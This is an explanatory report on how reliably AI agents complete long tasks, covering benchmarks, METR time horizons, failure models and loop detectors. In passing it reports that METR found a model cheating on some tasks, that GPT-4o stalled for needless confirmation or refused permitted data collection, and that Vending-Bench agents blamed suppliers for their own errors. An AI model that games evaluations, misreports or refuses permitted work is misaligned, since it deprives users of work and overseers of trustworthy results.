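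Both environments were easier than the open goals that people gave AutoGPT. ALFWorld listed every available action at each step, and WebShop showed the buttons on the page. Yang and colleagues also added one to three worked examples of how to use the tools, because the agents did poorly without them. A WebShop run ended when the agent made a purchase or reached a limit. Someone who asks for market research gives the agent no list of actions and no event that marks the end of the work. The scores therefore probably overstate how well AutoGPT worked for its users. The shopping agent still got about two thirds of its purchases wrong, which makes it hard to accept Yang and colleagues' view that it had potential for practical use.

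### Suggestions from a smaller model

Yang and colleagues also tried adding advice to the prompt. At each step, the small trained model suggested either one action or its top five, and the program told the language model to use these as a reference but make its own decision. In WebShop, one suggestion raised GPT-4's success rate from 24% to 30%, and five raised it to 32%. In ALFWorld, one suggestion raised it from 48.5% to 51.5%. These gains could be due to chance, since they amount to at most four more successful requests in WebShop and four more successful games in ALFWorld.

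The advice raised GPT-3.5's success rate in WebShop from 12% to as much as 23%, but reduced its successes in ALFWorld from ten games to four. The small model that gave the ALFWorld advice was itself prone to action loops. In most of the games it didn't finish, it repeated meaningless actions, such as going to the same shelf dozens of times, until it ran out of steps. This model didn't prompt itself or write thoughts or plans, so an agent can get into an action loop without doing any of these.

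The small model's suggestions could also lead GPT-3.5 to repeat the small model's loops. In one game, GPT-3.5 had to examine a mug under a desk lamp. It had just tried to go to shelf 2 and received the reply "Nothing happens." The small model suggested going to shelf 2, and GPT-3.5 did so, writing in the criticism field that it had not examined the shelf thoroughly enough the first time. When it played the same game without suggestions, it looked at shelf 2 and moved on to shelf 3. GPT-4 was better at ignoring bad advice and rejected about 85% of the suggestions in ALFWorld, compared with 77% for GPT-3.5.

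### General questions

WebShop and ALFWorld each confine an agent to one simulated environment. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested assistants on 466 questions about the real world, many of which require searching the web or reading files. Each question has one short correct answer, so a program can mark the replies. One of the researchers, Craig Swift, worked at AutoGPT.

The questions have three levels. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. One asks how many people enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website. Level 2 questions take roughly five to ten steps and several tools. Level 3 questions can take any number of steps. One starts from a photograph of two astronauts, and the assistant must identify the smaller one's astronaut group and find which of its members spent the least time in space.

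People answered 92% of the questions correctly, taking about 6 minutes for the simplest and 17 for the most complex. GPT-4 with plugins, which let it use outside tools, got 15% overall, with no more than 30% at Level 1 and 0% at Level 3. *Eliza* (2025), a paper on a later agent system, lists AutoGPT's scores with GPT-4 as 15.05% at Level 1, 0.63% at Level 2 and 0% at Level 3. For GPT-4 without tools, it lists 9.68%, 1.89% and 0%.

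These second-hand scores partly conflict with the original account. Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT's results disappointing at Level 2 and even at Level 1, compared with GPT-4 without plugins, but AutoGPT is ahead at Level 1 in the later table. The Level 1 percentages correspond to 14 correct answers out of 93 for AutoGPT and 9 for GPT-4, so a different set of questions or a different run could easily have reversed the order. AutoGPT's Level 2 score corresponds to one correct answer out of 159. In both accounts, AutoGPT failed almost completely once a question needed several tools.

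The comparison with the plugins is unfair to AutoGPT in one respect, because a researcher chose the plugins for each question by hand, while AutoGPT had to choose its own tools. Mialon and colleagues therefore describe the plugin score as an estimate of what GPT-4 could do with well-chosen tools. They suspect that AutoGPT's prompt or its settings for GPT-4 were limiting its performance, and call for a new evaluation. GAIA marks only the final answer, so readers can't tell from the score whether a wrong answer came from an action loop, a false statement or a misread web page.

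### Runs that ended at the limit

*AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) tested 27 models in eight environments, including versions of WebShop and ALFWorld, and recorded how runs ended. It didn't use AutoGPT, but its program ran a similar cycle, with only a thought and an action at each step. The table shows the average outcomes. "Completed" means the run ended normally, whether or not the answer was right. The few runs missing from the table ran out of context.

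| Environment | Reached the limit | Completed | Invalid reply or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 82.5% | 14.0% | 0% |
| Knowledge graph | 67.9% | 30.1% | 0% |
| Web browsing | 35.0% | 56.6% | 8.4% |
| Web shopping | 27.8% | 54.9% | 17.2% |
| Operating system | 23.9% | 75.0% | 0.9% |
| Household | 22.1% | 13.1% | 64.1% |
| Database | 8.0% | 37.9% | 53.3% |
| Card game | 0% | 51.2% | 48.7% |

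The share of runs that reached the limit can include runs without loops, because Liu and colleagues counted a run if the agent used up its turns or if it kept generating the same text for many turns. An agent that made steady progress but needed more time is therefore counted together with one that was stuck. The highest figure comes from puzzles in which the agent has to reconstruct a strange story by asking a host questions that can be answered only with "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". The game ends early only if the agent works out the main plot, so most weak players will reach the limit even if they never repeat a question.

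A low figure can also understate an agent's tendency to loop. In the household environment, nearly two thirds of runs ended because the agent chose an action that didn't exist, and some of these agents might have looped if their runs had continued. The program also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 3,500 tokens, which may have caused some repeats in long runs.

Open models reached the limit in 36.9% of runs and commercial ones in 24.9%. This suggests that weaker models got stuck more often, but they may just have been slower. Telling the two apart requires reading the transcripts, and one that Liu and colleagues published contains an unmistakable loop.

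In one run, GPT-3.5 had to put a clean bar of soap on a bathroom countertop. It opened cabinet 1, found only a cloth and closed the cabinet. It then tried to examine cabinet 2 without going to it first, and the environment returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed. GPT-3.5 output an apology for the confusion, examined cabinet 1, opened it and found the cloth again. It repeated this cycle of four actions several times and ended by requesting cabinet 2 over and over. The thoughts it wrote sounded reasonable throughout, but it never used the command "go to cabinet 2".

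GPT-4 solved the same task. It searched all four cabinets, both sinks and the toilet, and then wrote that the room contained no soap. This wasn't a valid action, so the environment returned "Nothing happens." GPT-4 then looked on the countertop and found the soap. If that statement had ended the run, as "task_complete" did in AutoGPT, GPT-4 would have failed one step before finding the soap.

With this simpler program, which writes only a thought and an action at each step, GPT-4 solved 78% of 50 household tasks, while AutoGPT solved 48.5% of 134 games. The prompts and the selection of tasks differed, so AutoGPT's design may not account for the whole gap. Still, the plan and criticism that AutoGPT adds at every step evidently did not guarantee better results.

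### Three frameworks in 2025

In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, Lu, Li and Huo (2025) tested three frameworks for building agents, TaskWeaver, MetaGPT and AutoGen. In these frameworks, a planner divides the request into smaller tasks, a second model call writes code for each one, and the program runs the code and returns the result or error to the planner.

The test had 34 tasks in web crawling (collecting data from websites), data analysis and file operations. The researchers left out tasks that no agent could solve even partly, so the success rates are higher than they would be on an unfiltered set.

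| Framework | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| TaskWeaver | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| MetaGPT | 47.1% | 50.0% |
| AutoGen | 38.2% | 50.0% |

The smaller model did better in all three frameworks. According to Lu, Li and Huo, the larger GPT-4o often wrote a valid plan and then stopped, either to ask the user for confirmation or because it refused to collect data from a website. They call this "overthinking". In one case, it asked whether to use a linear analysis, although the task description already specified one. AutoGPT's rule against asking the user for help would have been useful there. The two models' scores differ by at most four tasks in each framework, so the smaller model's lead may not hold on other tasks.

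Lu, Li and Huo also measured how TaskWeaver's success rate depended on the maximum number of iterations. With one or two iterations, it solved nothing. The rate rose quickly between 3 and 10 iterations and hardly at all after that. A limit of 10 would therefore have reduced TaskWeaver's success rate very little on these tasks, though longer tasks would need a higher limit. The curve can't show whether the remaining runs were looping or trying new ideas that didn't work.

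Three of the researchers read the logs of all 104 failed runs out of 204 and sorted the causes by phase. Planning failures include unsuitable or unrealistic plans and what they call failed self-refinement, in which the agent repeats the same failed task in an infinite loop. Execution failures include faulty code, neglected tools and missing files or software. In the final phase, an agent may lose part of the conversation, give its answer in the wrong format or reach the maximum number of rounds.

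A single run can fit more than one of these categories and, as with AgentBench, the way a run ended doesn't reveal why it failed. In one example, an agent requested a column of data and got an error because the column's name contained an extra space. It then tried to retrieve the whole row, got an empty table, and kept failing this way until it reached the limit. The log ends with an exceeded limit, but the run failed because the agent never used the error to find the correct name.

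### GAIA scores since 2023

GAIA scores have risen steeply since AutoGPT scored about 5%. *Long Term Memory* (2024) reports that Omne, a system built on GPT-4o and OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 40.53% on the test questions, whose answers are secret, and 46.06% on the 165 validation questions, whose answers are public. Validation scores may be too high if a model has seen the answers in training or finds them online.

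A year later, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported a best result of 64.8% on GAIA's public questions, from an agent using Claude Opus 4 in a run that cost $666. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 64.2% with the same agent program for $122, so Opus 4 got one more question right for an additional $543. These results are from October 2025. The leading developers have released much stronger models since then, so the best GAIA score as of late 2026 is probably higher.

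## How reliable are agents on long and open-ended tasks now?

Agents have improved much since AutoGPT scored about 5% on GAIA, but a GAIA question takes a person only minutes to answer. Users now give agents work that would take a person hours or days, so there are many more chances for something to go wrong. By late 2026, agents had completed some very large jobs but still failed at many small ones, so a task's length alone isn't enough to predict whether an agent will finish it.

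### How errors compound

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. Its chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p^n$. With $p = 0.99$, it would complete a 100-step task about 37% of the time. To complete the task 90% of the time, it would need to get about 99.9% of its steps right.

Real agents can recover from errors, but the formula doesn't account for this. If the agent in the example notices and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its chance of success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. An agent that keeps repeating a failed action has not recovered, even though its run continues.

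Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose the agent understands the task in 80% of its runs and gets 99.9% of the steps in those runs right. In the other 20% it misunderstands the task and gets only 95.4% right. The average is still 99% per step, but the agent now completes 73% of its runs, because most of the errors fall in runs that were going to fail anyway. Dependence between errors can also lower the completion rate. With self-conditioning, for example, earlier mistakes make later ones more likely, so an agent's accuracy at the first step overstates its chance of reaching the last.

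The formula is therefore useful as a warning about long tasks, but it predicts success rates poorly. To find out how success actually falls with length, researchers have to test agents on tasks of different lengths.

### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, has done the best-known work of this kind. Its staff first estimate how long a skilled person needs for each task in a collection of software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems. They run each agent six times per task and fit a curve to its success rate. Zhao (2026) writes this curve as

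$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a human takes to do the task, $\beta$ controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the agent's 50% time horizon. This is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. The 80% horizon is defined the same way and equals $h \times 4^{-1/\beta}$.

A five-hour horizon measures how hard a task the agent can do, not how long it can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

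An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview has the highest values in METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Its 50% horizon is about 17.4 hours (95% confidence interval 8.5 to 55.1 hours), and its 80% horizon is about 3.1 hours. METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and only 5 of the 228 tasks take people that long. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), METR's Ajeya Cotra adds that the human times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements.

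Cheating can distort the results even more. METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

The tasks are also tidier than most work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program can score every task, none involves other agents, and a mistake seldom does much harm. An agent that recovers well from mistakes in these tests could do worse in a job where one wrong email or deleted file can't be undone. METR also reports that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

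On 20 November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still growing exponentially.

### A half-life for agents

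The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the falling success rates. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying substance:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate, so an agent that completes 50% of one-day tasks completes 25% of two-day tasks. This is the same $p^n$ formula as before, where $n$ is now the number of minutes instead of steps.

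The model also predicts the 80% horizon from the 50% horizon, because their ratio is always $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5$, or 0.322. The best agent in METR's data at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. The model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR estimated 15 minutes. Ord considered this close enough given the noise in the data. He took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any subtask fails the whole task, and that agents are not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

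The half-life model was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. On METR's original set of tasks, Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes. From that, the half-life model predicts an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR estimated 27 minutes.

METR has since expanded its set of tasks and corrected an error in its method. The table compares the model's predictions with the newer estimates that Metavert lists.

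| Model | 50% horizon | Predicted 80% horizon | METR's 80% horizon (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 minutes | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 minutes | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 110 minutes | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 124 minutes | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 minutes | 70 minutes (27–170) |
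| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | 17.4 hours | 336 minutes | 186 minutes (96–402) |

The gap for Opus 4.5 has narrowed, and the prediction now lies inside METR's interval. For most of these models, the difference taken alone could be noise, but all six estimates are below the prediction, by factors of 1.4 to 3.3. The six results are not independent evidence, because the models attempted the same tasks. Still, anyone who used the half-life model to decide how much work to give an agent would probably expect too much of the agent.

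### Why the 80% horizon is so short

Tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty, and this alone could produce the gap. For example, an agent could have a half-life of 18 hours on 60% of tasks and 29 minutes on the other 40%, with a constant failure rate within each group. It would then succeed on 80% of 27-minute tasks and 50% of 289-minute tasks, which are the figures for Opus 4.5 on the original tasks. Most of the early failures would come from the hard group. By 289 minutes, nearly all the successes would come from the easy group, so the overall success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer.

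Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote, and data from METR suggest that it is realistic. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Another explanation is that the failure rate falls during a task. An agent might be most likely to go wrong at the start, when it has to understand the instructions, and less likely to fail once it has a working plan. Ord came to favour this view in February 2026 and wrote that agents probably don't have a constant failure rate after all.

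However, *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that METR's curves can't be used to distinguish between these explanations. If the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, as it is for every model in the table, some mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, reproduces the curve exactly. Failure rates that rise during each task can reproduce it too.

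Repeated runs can show whether an agent's failure rate changes during a task. If the rate stays constant throughout each task, two attempts at a one-hour task carry as much risk of failure as one attempt at a two-hour task. Both short attempts should then succeed as often as the single long one, whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks. If both succeed more often than that, the failure rate rises during the task, and if less often, it falls.

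Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. In the original data, the rate seemed to rise for all five leading models. In the newer data, it appeared to rise for nine of ten leading models in the main analysis, but for none when Zhao kept only the tasks whose human times METR had obtained by timing people.

The test also relies on strong assumptions, such as that long tasks are not inherently harder per minute than short ones. If long tasks are harder, success will fall faster with length even if the agent never becomes more error-prone as it works. A single author produced the analysis, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding. The analysis gives good reason to doubt that the failure rate falls as an agent works, but it is weaker evidence that the rate rises.

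The 80% horizon may also be hard to measure precisely. When METR changed its tasks and method, its estimate of Opus 4.5's 50% horizon stayed at about 294 minutes, but its estimate of the 80% horizon rose from 27 to 49 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI systems. If an agent succeeds about 80% of the time throughout this range, a small change in the data can change the estimated horizon substantially.

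Estimates for higher success rates are even more uncertain. At a 99% success rate, the half-life model gives Opus 4.5 a horizon of about 4 minutes, while the type of curve METR uses gives less than one minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a single broken task could distort the result.

### Succeeding on every attempt

Someone who uses an agent every day needs to know whether it will succeed each time. *τ-bench*, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, popularised a measure of this called pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds on all of $k$ attempts at the same task. If its success rate on task $i$ is $p_i$, the score over $N$ tasks is

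$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^k$$

An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts at a task has a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, because $0.9^8 \approx 0.43$. But an agent that averages 90% over many tasks may always succeed on nine tasks out of ten and always fail on the tenth. In that case its pass^8, the average chance of succeeding on all eight attempts at a task, is 90%.

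GPT-5's results on tasks of around two hours are closer to the second pattern. If it always succeeded on a third of these tasks, never on another third, and half the time on the rest, its average success rate would be 50% and its pass^8 would be about 33%. If it instead succeeded half the time on every task, its pass^8 would be only 0.4%.

Other analyses of METR's data have found similar consistency. Zhao cites a calculation that all of an agent's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, when about 60% would be expected if the runs were independent. Zhao also cites an estimate by Merlet Echavarría that requiring an agent to succeed four times out of four shortens the 50% horizon by a factor of about 2.4, compared with a factor of four if the failure rate were constant on every task.

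This consistency is useful only if the user can tell in advance which tasks the agent will fail. Otherwise, any new task may fail, and retrying it may only add to the cost, because an agent that has failed a task once will often fail it again.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group at Princeton University, borrows ideas from fields such as nuclear power, where engineers try to work out how a system can fail before it does. It treats consistency, robustness and predictability as separate parts of reliability. An agent is consistent if it behaves the same way when it repeats a task under identical conditions. It is robust if its performance declines gradually when conditions are worse than expected, for example when a tool is unavailable. It is predictable if it can recognise when it is likely to fail.

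The last of these matters most for an agent stuck in a loop, which could stop and ask for help if it recognised that it was unlikely to succeed. An agent that is merely consistent could still get stuck at the same point every time. The Princeton group argues that more capable models are not automatically more reliable, so evaluators should measure reliability separately.

Researchers can also look for the step at which an agent goes wrong. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) follows agents for up to 20 steps in a setting where making a "claim" ends the run. For each step, it estimates the chance that an agent that hasn't yet made the claim will do so. METR's success rates can't show this because they are based only on how each run ended.

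### Running a vending machine

METR's tasks have a definite end, but AutoGPT's users often asked for something that could go on indefinitely, such as running a business. Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025) tests this kind of task by having an agent keep a simulated vending machine stocked and make money. Each part of the job is simple, so the test mainly measures whether the agent can keep acting sensibly over a long period.

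The agents' performance often deteriorated as the runs went on. Results also varied widely between runs of the same model, which could make a profit in one and fail completely in another. In some breakdowns, the agent misread an event, such as when a delivery would arrive, and then acted on the mistake. For example, an agent may treat goods as delivered before they arrive and send someone to stock the machine with them. It may then attribute the resulting error to the machine or the supplier, which would start a hallucination loop.

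The $p^n$ formula doesn't fit this kind of work, because one mistake seldom ends the business. A late order might mean a few days of lost sales, which a good agent can make up. But a mistake can also hurt the business long afterward, because an agent with less cash can buy less stock. So two agents that make the same number of mistakes can end up with very different amounts of money.

Later tests have made the job longer and more complicated. According to *AutoVend* (2026), Vending-Bench 2 extends the simulation to a full year, and in another version several agents compete, each with its own machine. Other simulations cover a supermarket or up to four online stores that share a warehouse. *AutoVend* warns that the final balance reveals little about why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent might lose money because it repeated a useless search for weeks, or because it set its prices too high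 on the first day.

### Research without a known answer

AI companies are especially interested in whether agents can do AI research, which combines programming with questions that nobody has answered yet. Kirgis and colleagues tested this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) by giving agents the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing, and the papers' authors graded the results.

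The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions. The original authors rejected both results. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, and another run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome.

Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, and authors who have spent months on a question may judge an unfamiliar approach harshly. But the same agents did both parts of the work in the same runs, so the difference in how well they did on each part is still informative. The agents had enough time and could keep working for days, so the length of the task probably wasn't why they failed.

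OpenAI has published figures on a much larger amount of work done by agents inside the company. According to OpenAI, as Help Net Security reported in September 2026, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Many of these successes therefore depended partly on the person supervising the agent.

In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave estimates of how often agents completed tasks on their own:

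| Human time needed | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Both rates rose quickly, but even in October an agent given half a day's work without supervision usually failed. The estimates come from OpenAI, which sells the agents it assessed. OpenAI also changed its method between September and November, so the two reports can't be combined into a single trend.

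The half-life model also fits these figures poorly. Tasks in the second row take twice as long as those in the first, so the model predicts a success rate of 21%, the square of the first row's 46%. This is well below the 35% that OpenAI reports. As with METR's tasks, a mixture of easy and hard work could explain why success falls more slowly than predicted.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam estimates from these figures that OpenAI's agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of about nine minutes. Mythos Preview, an older model than the ones OpenAI used in October, reaches 80% on METR's tasks of about three hours.

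Part of this difference comes from how each organisation measures human time. METR's testers are skilled but new to the task, and someone who knows the project can be up to ten times faster, according to Naam. A task that takes METR's testers three hours might take an OpenAI researcher only 20 minutes. The rest may come from the work itself, which is less clearly defined than a benchmark task. Naam also adjusted OpenAI's figures upward to allow for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools, so his figure of 16 minutes is an estimate.

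### Porting Bun to Rust

A much larger job went well in 2026. Bun is a program for running JavaScript that includes a package manager, a test runner and a tool for bundling code. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in the programming language Zig, and it had many crashes caused by errors in managing memory. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Sumner describes using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the translation into Rust, a language designed to prevent such errors.

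Sumner had been promising an account of the rewrite since 9 May and published it on 8 July. Willison (2026) says this delay was significantly longer than the rewrite itself, which must therefore have taken well under two months. According to freek.dev's *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner had thought that a rewrite by hand would mean pausing work on new features for a year.

The goal of translating Bun was unusually clear because the old program already did what the new one had to do. Bun also had a large set of tests, so when translated code behaved differently, the agents could use a failing test to find the problem. A translation can also be divided into many smaller pieces, and an agent can check each one before starting the next, which makes an early mistake less likely to spread through the rest of the work.

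Sumner, who knew the code better than anyone, designed a process for the agents rather than leaving them to run unattended from a single prompt, as AutoGPT was meant to. Willison describes trial runs and "adversarial review", in which agents look for faults in other agents' work. The port is strong evidence that agents can contribute to a very large project under expert direction, but it doesn't show that they could have planned the project themselves.

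It is also a single success that its developer chose to write about. Sumner discloses that Anthropic, which makes Claude, acquired Bun in December 2025 and now employs him. Someone who gave up on a similar port would be much less likely to write about it, so the case can't show how often such projects succeed. Tests also can't catch mistakes in behavior they don't cover.

### Does a clear goal matter more than length?

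The Bun port took weeks and succeeded, while the research projects took six days and failed at the part that had no test. This suggests that an agent's ability to check its work matters more than how long the work takes. METR's November update also suggests this. One of its tasks was to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

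A clear test can help an agent both during a run and before it. During a run, a failed test is external feedback, which can correct a false belief before the agent builds on it. Before the run, developers can use automatic tests to train the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from many scored attempts. Models may therefore be better at programming than at judging arguments only because they have had more of this training. In that case, giving an agent a clearer goal would help less than the comparison suggests.

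These comparisons can't separate the two effects, because translating a program and answering a new research question differ in many ways besides whether a test exists. A better experiment would give the same model the same task with and without access to the tests. Shinn and colleagues made a similar comparison using Reflexion, but it was small and the problems were short.

Agents can make little progress even when the goal is clear and success is easy to measure. METR also tested agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that agents could spend up to $10,000 per run, starting from a version that people had already improved many times. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5% faster. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to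 be random variation.

METR estimated that a person needs about 16 hours of work, costing around $2,500, to make a 1% improvement, though it considers this figure very uncertain. Most of that time goes into ideas that don't work. An agent can see from the timer that an idea has failed, but it has to come up with a better one itself, which resembles the hard step in Pipis and colleagues' theory of loops.

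OpenAI's figures also show no simple link between agents' success and whether a program can test their work. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, which has a fairly clear goal, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the software that runs its models, even though a program can test code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, which usually have no automatic test, and on 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure.

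The communication tasks may have been shorter or easier, and a reader may accept a slightly flawed summary, whereas a small error can stop a program from working. Even so, the figures don't support a simple rule that agents do best where a program can check the result. A clear test seems to help more when the agent already has a reasonable idea of what to try, as in a translation, than when finding the idea is the difficult part.

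### What these results leave out about loops

None of the main figures in these studies measures how often agents loop. METR's horizons are based on whether an agent succeeded, so a run that repeats the same search until it reaches the token limit counts the same as one that quickly ends with a wrong answer. OpenAI's success rates have the same limitation. *Vending-Bench* comes closest, because it describes agents that became stuck after a mistake, but it scores agents by how much money they made.

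Longer horizons therefore don't show how much less often agents loop, because a model could improve by making fewer mistakes of other kinds. Successful runs can also contain loops, which cost money without affecting the score. Chen and colleagues' loop rate for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite is more direct evidence that the problem persists, although it comes from programming puzzles and a small, fast model.

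High consistency doesn't rule out loops, because an agent that gets stuck at the same point in all six of METR's runs has perfectly consistent results. Counting repeated actions in METR's existing records of its runs would show whether loops become more common as tasks get longer.

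## Can a loop be detected early and broken?

A program can recognise the simplest action loop after three or four identical steps. Other loops are harder to detect, because the agent keeps changing its wording or its arguments without getting closer to the goal. A detector can miss such a loop, or mistake useful work for one and interrupt it.

### Step limits

A limit on steps or spending is the simplest detector. It ends every run if it covers every route back to another model call, but Hou and colleagues found 47 projects where it did not. A limit also acts late, so if the laptop agent gets stuck at step 5 and the limit is 50, the agent wastes 45 steps.

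Lowering the step limit may barely reduce an agent's success rate. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) tested small models that operate a desktop computer by clicking and typing. On 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark, doubling the limit from 50 steps to 100 raised Qwen3-VL-30B's success rate only from 35.3% to 35.4%, while OpenCUA-7B's fell from 27.2% to 26.1%. Few of the runs still going at step 50 seem to have needed only more steps to succeed.

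The program should also record why each run ended. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) recommends separate labels for success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled and exhausted, so that nobody mistakes a run that used up its budget for one that finished the job.

### Matching calls and results

A program can act sooner by looking for identical calls. The version below also compares their results, and raises an alarm when the same call has returned the same result four times in the last ten steps.

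```
window = empty list
after every step:
    add (tool, arguments, observation) to window
    keep only the last 10 entries
    if the newest entry occurs 4 times in window:
        raise alarm
```

The table compares this rule with a simpler one that ignores the observations, using six invented runs of ten steps each. The agent works normally in the first three runs and is stuck in the last three.

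| Run | Calls only | Calls and results |
|---|---|---|
| Status check returns "running" nine times, then "done" | False alarm at step 4 | False alarm at step 4 |
| Status check returns "10%", "20%" and so on | False alarm at step 4 | No alarm |
| Five edits, each followed by the same test, with fewer failures each time | False alarm at step 8 | No alarm |
| Same missing file, same error | Alarm at step 4 | Alarm at step 4 |
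| Same missing file, error includes the time of day | Alarm at step 4 | Missed |
| A new guess at the filename each time, same error | Missed | Missed |

The simpler rule raises three false alarms and misses one loop. Comparing the results reduces the false alarms to one but adds a second miss. The program can avoid that miss by removing the time of day from the errors before comparing them. Raising the threshold from four to ten would prevent the remaining false alarm, but a stuck agent could then repeat itself ten times before the alarm went off.

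Lee and Choi measured the effect of an overly sensitive loop detector. Qwen3-VL-8B completed 32.8% of the OSWorld tasks without a detector. It completed 34.8% when detecting three similar actions within a short window triggered suggestions of other actions. When two similar actions were enough, the rate was only 33.0%, perhaps because the detector interrupted useful repetition. Results varied by about one percentage point between repeated tests, so the exact gap is uncertain.

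### Detectors in use

OpenHands has a loop detector that is on by default. It looks for four identical pairs of action and observation, an action that leads to errors three times, two pairs that keep alternating, and three messages in a row from the agent without progress. It ignores timestamps but counts two actions as identical only if the agent's thoughts also match, so an agent that rewords its thought before each identical command could go undetected by the check for repeated actions.

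OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* describes a more cautious design, in which the main detector is off by default. Once turned on, it warns after 10 repeats and blocks the call after 20 if the results are also identical. It has a separate rule for tools that poll, and it ignores details such as how long a command took. The documentation recommends it for smaller models and says flagship models rarely need it.

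OpenRouter, a service that gives programs access to many models, counts a repeat only if the model makes the same call again after receiving the result. Five identical calls sent at once therefore count as one. Developers can choose which arguments to compare, so that a new timestamp doesn't hide a loop. They can also exempt calls that repeat harmlessly. According to the documentation, the detector misses an idea repeated in different words.

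Detectors that look for repeated text can also mistake correct text for a loop. In *False positive in Agent Looping detection*, a Cursor user reports asking for the internet address 2001:db8::1 in binary. The correct answer contains 98 zeros in a row, and Cursor cut the reply off as a loop.

### When an alarm justifies stopping a run

Stopping a healthy run wastes the money already spent on it, while stopping a stuck run saves the cost of its remaining steps. In the earlier example of a 50-step run costing $8.10 without caching, the first 20 steps cost $1.44 and the other 30 cost $6.66. Suppose a stuck run would continue to step 50 and a healthy run would have to start again after a false alarm. Stopping at step 20 then saves money on average if at least 18% of alarms are correct, because $1.44 is 18% of $8.10.

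By step 40, the user has spent $5.28, so at least 65% of alarms would have to be correct. An early alarm can be useful even if it is often wrong, but a late one needs to be more reliable. This calculation leaves out the user's time and any harm from repeated actions, such as sending the same email twice. A warning or a second check would cost less than stopping the run.

### Similar drafts

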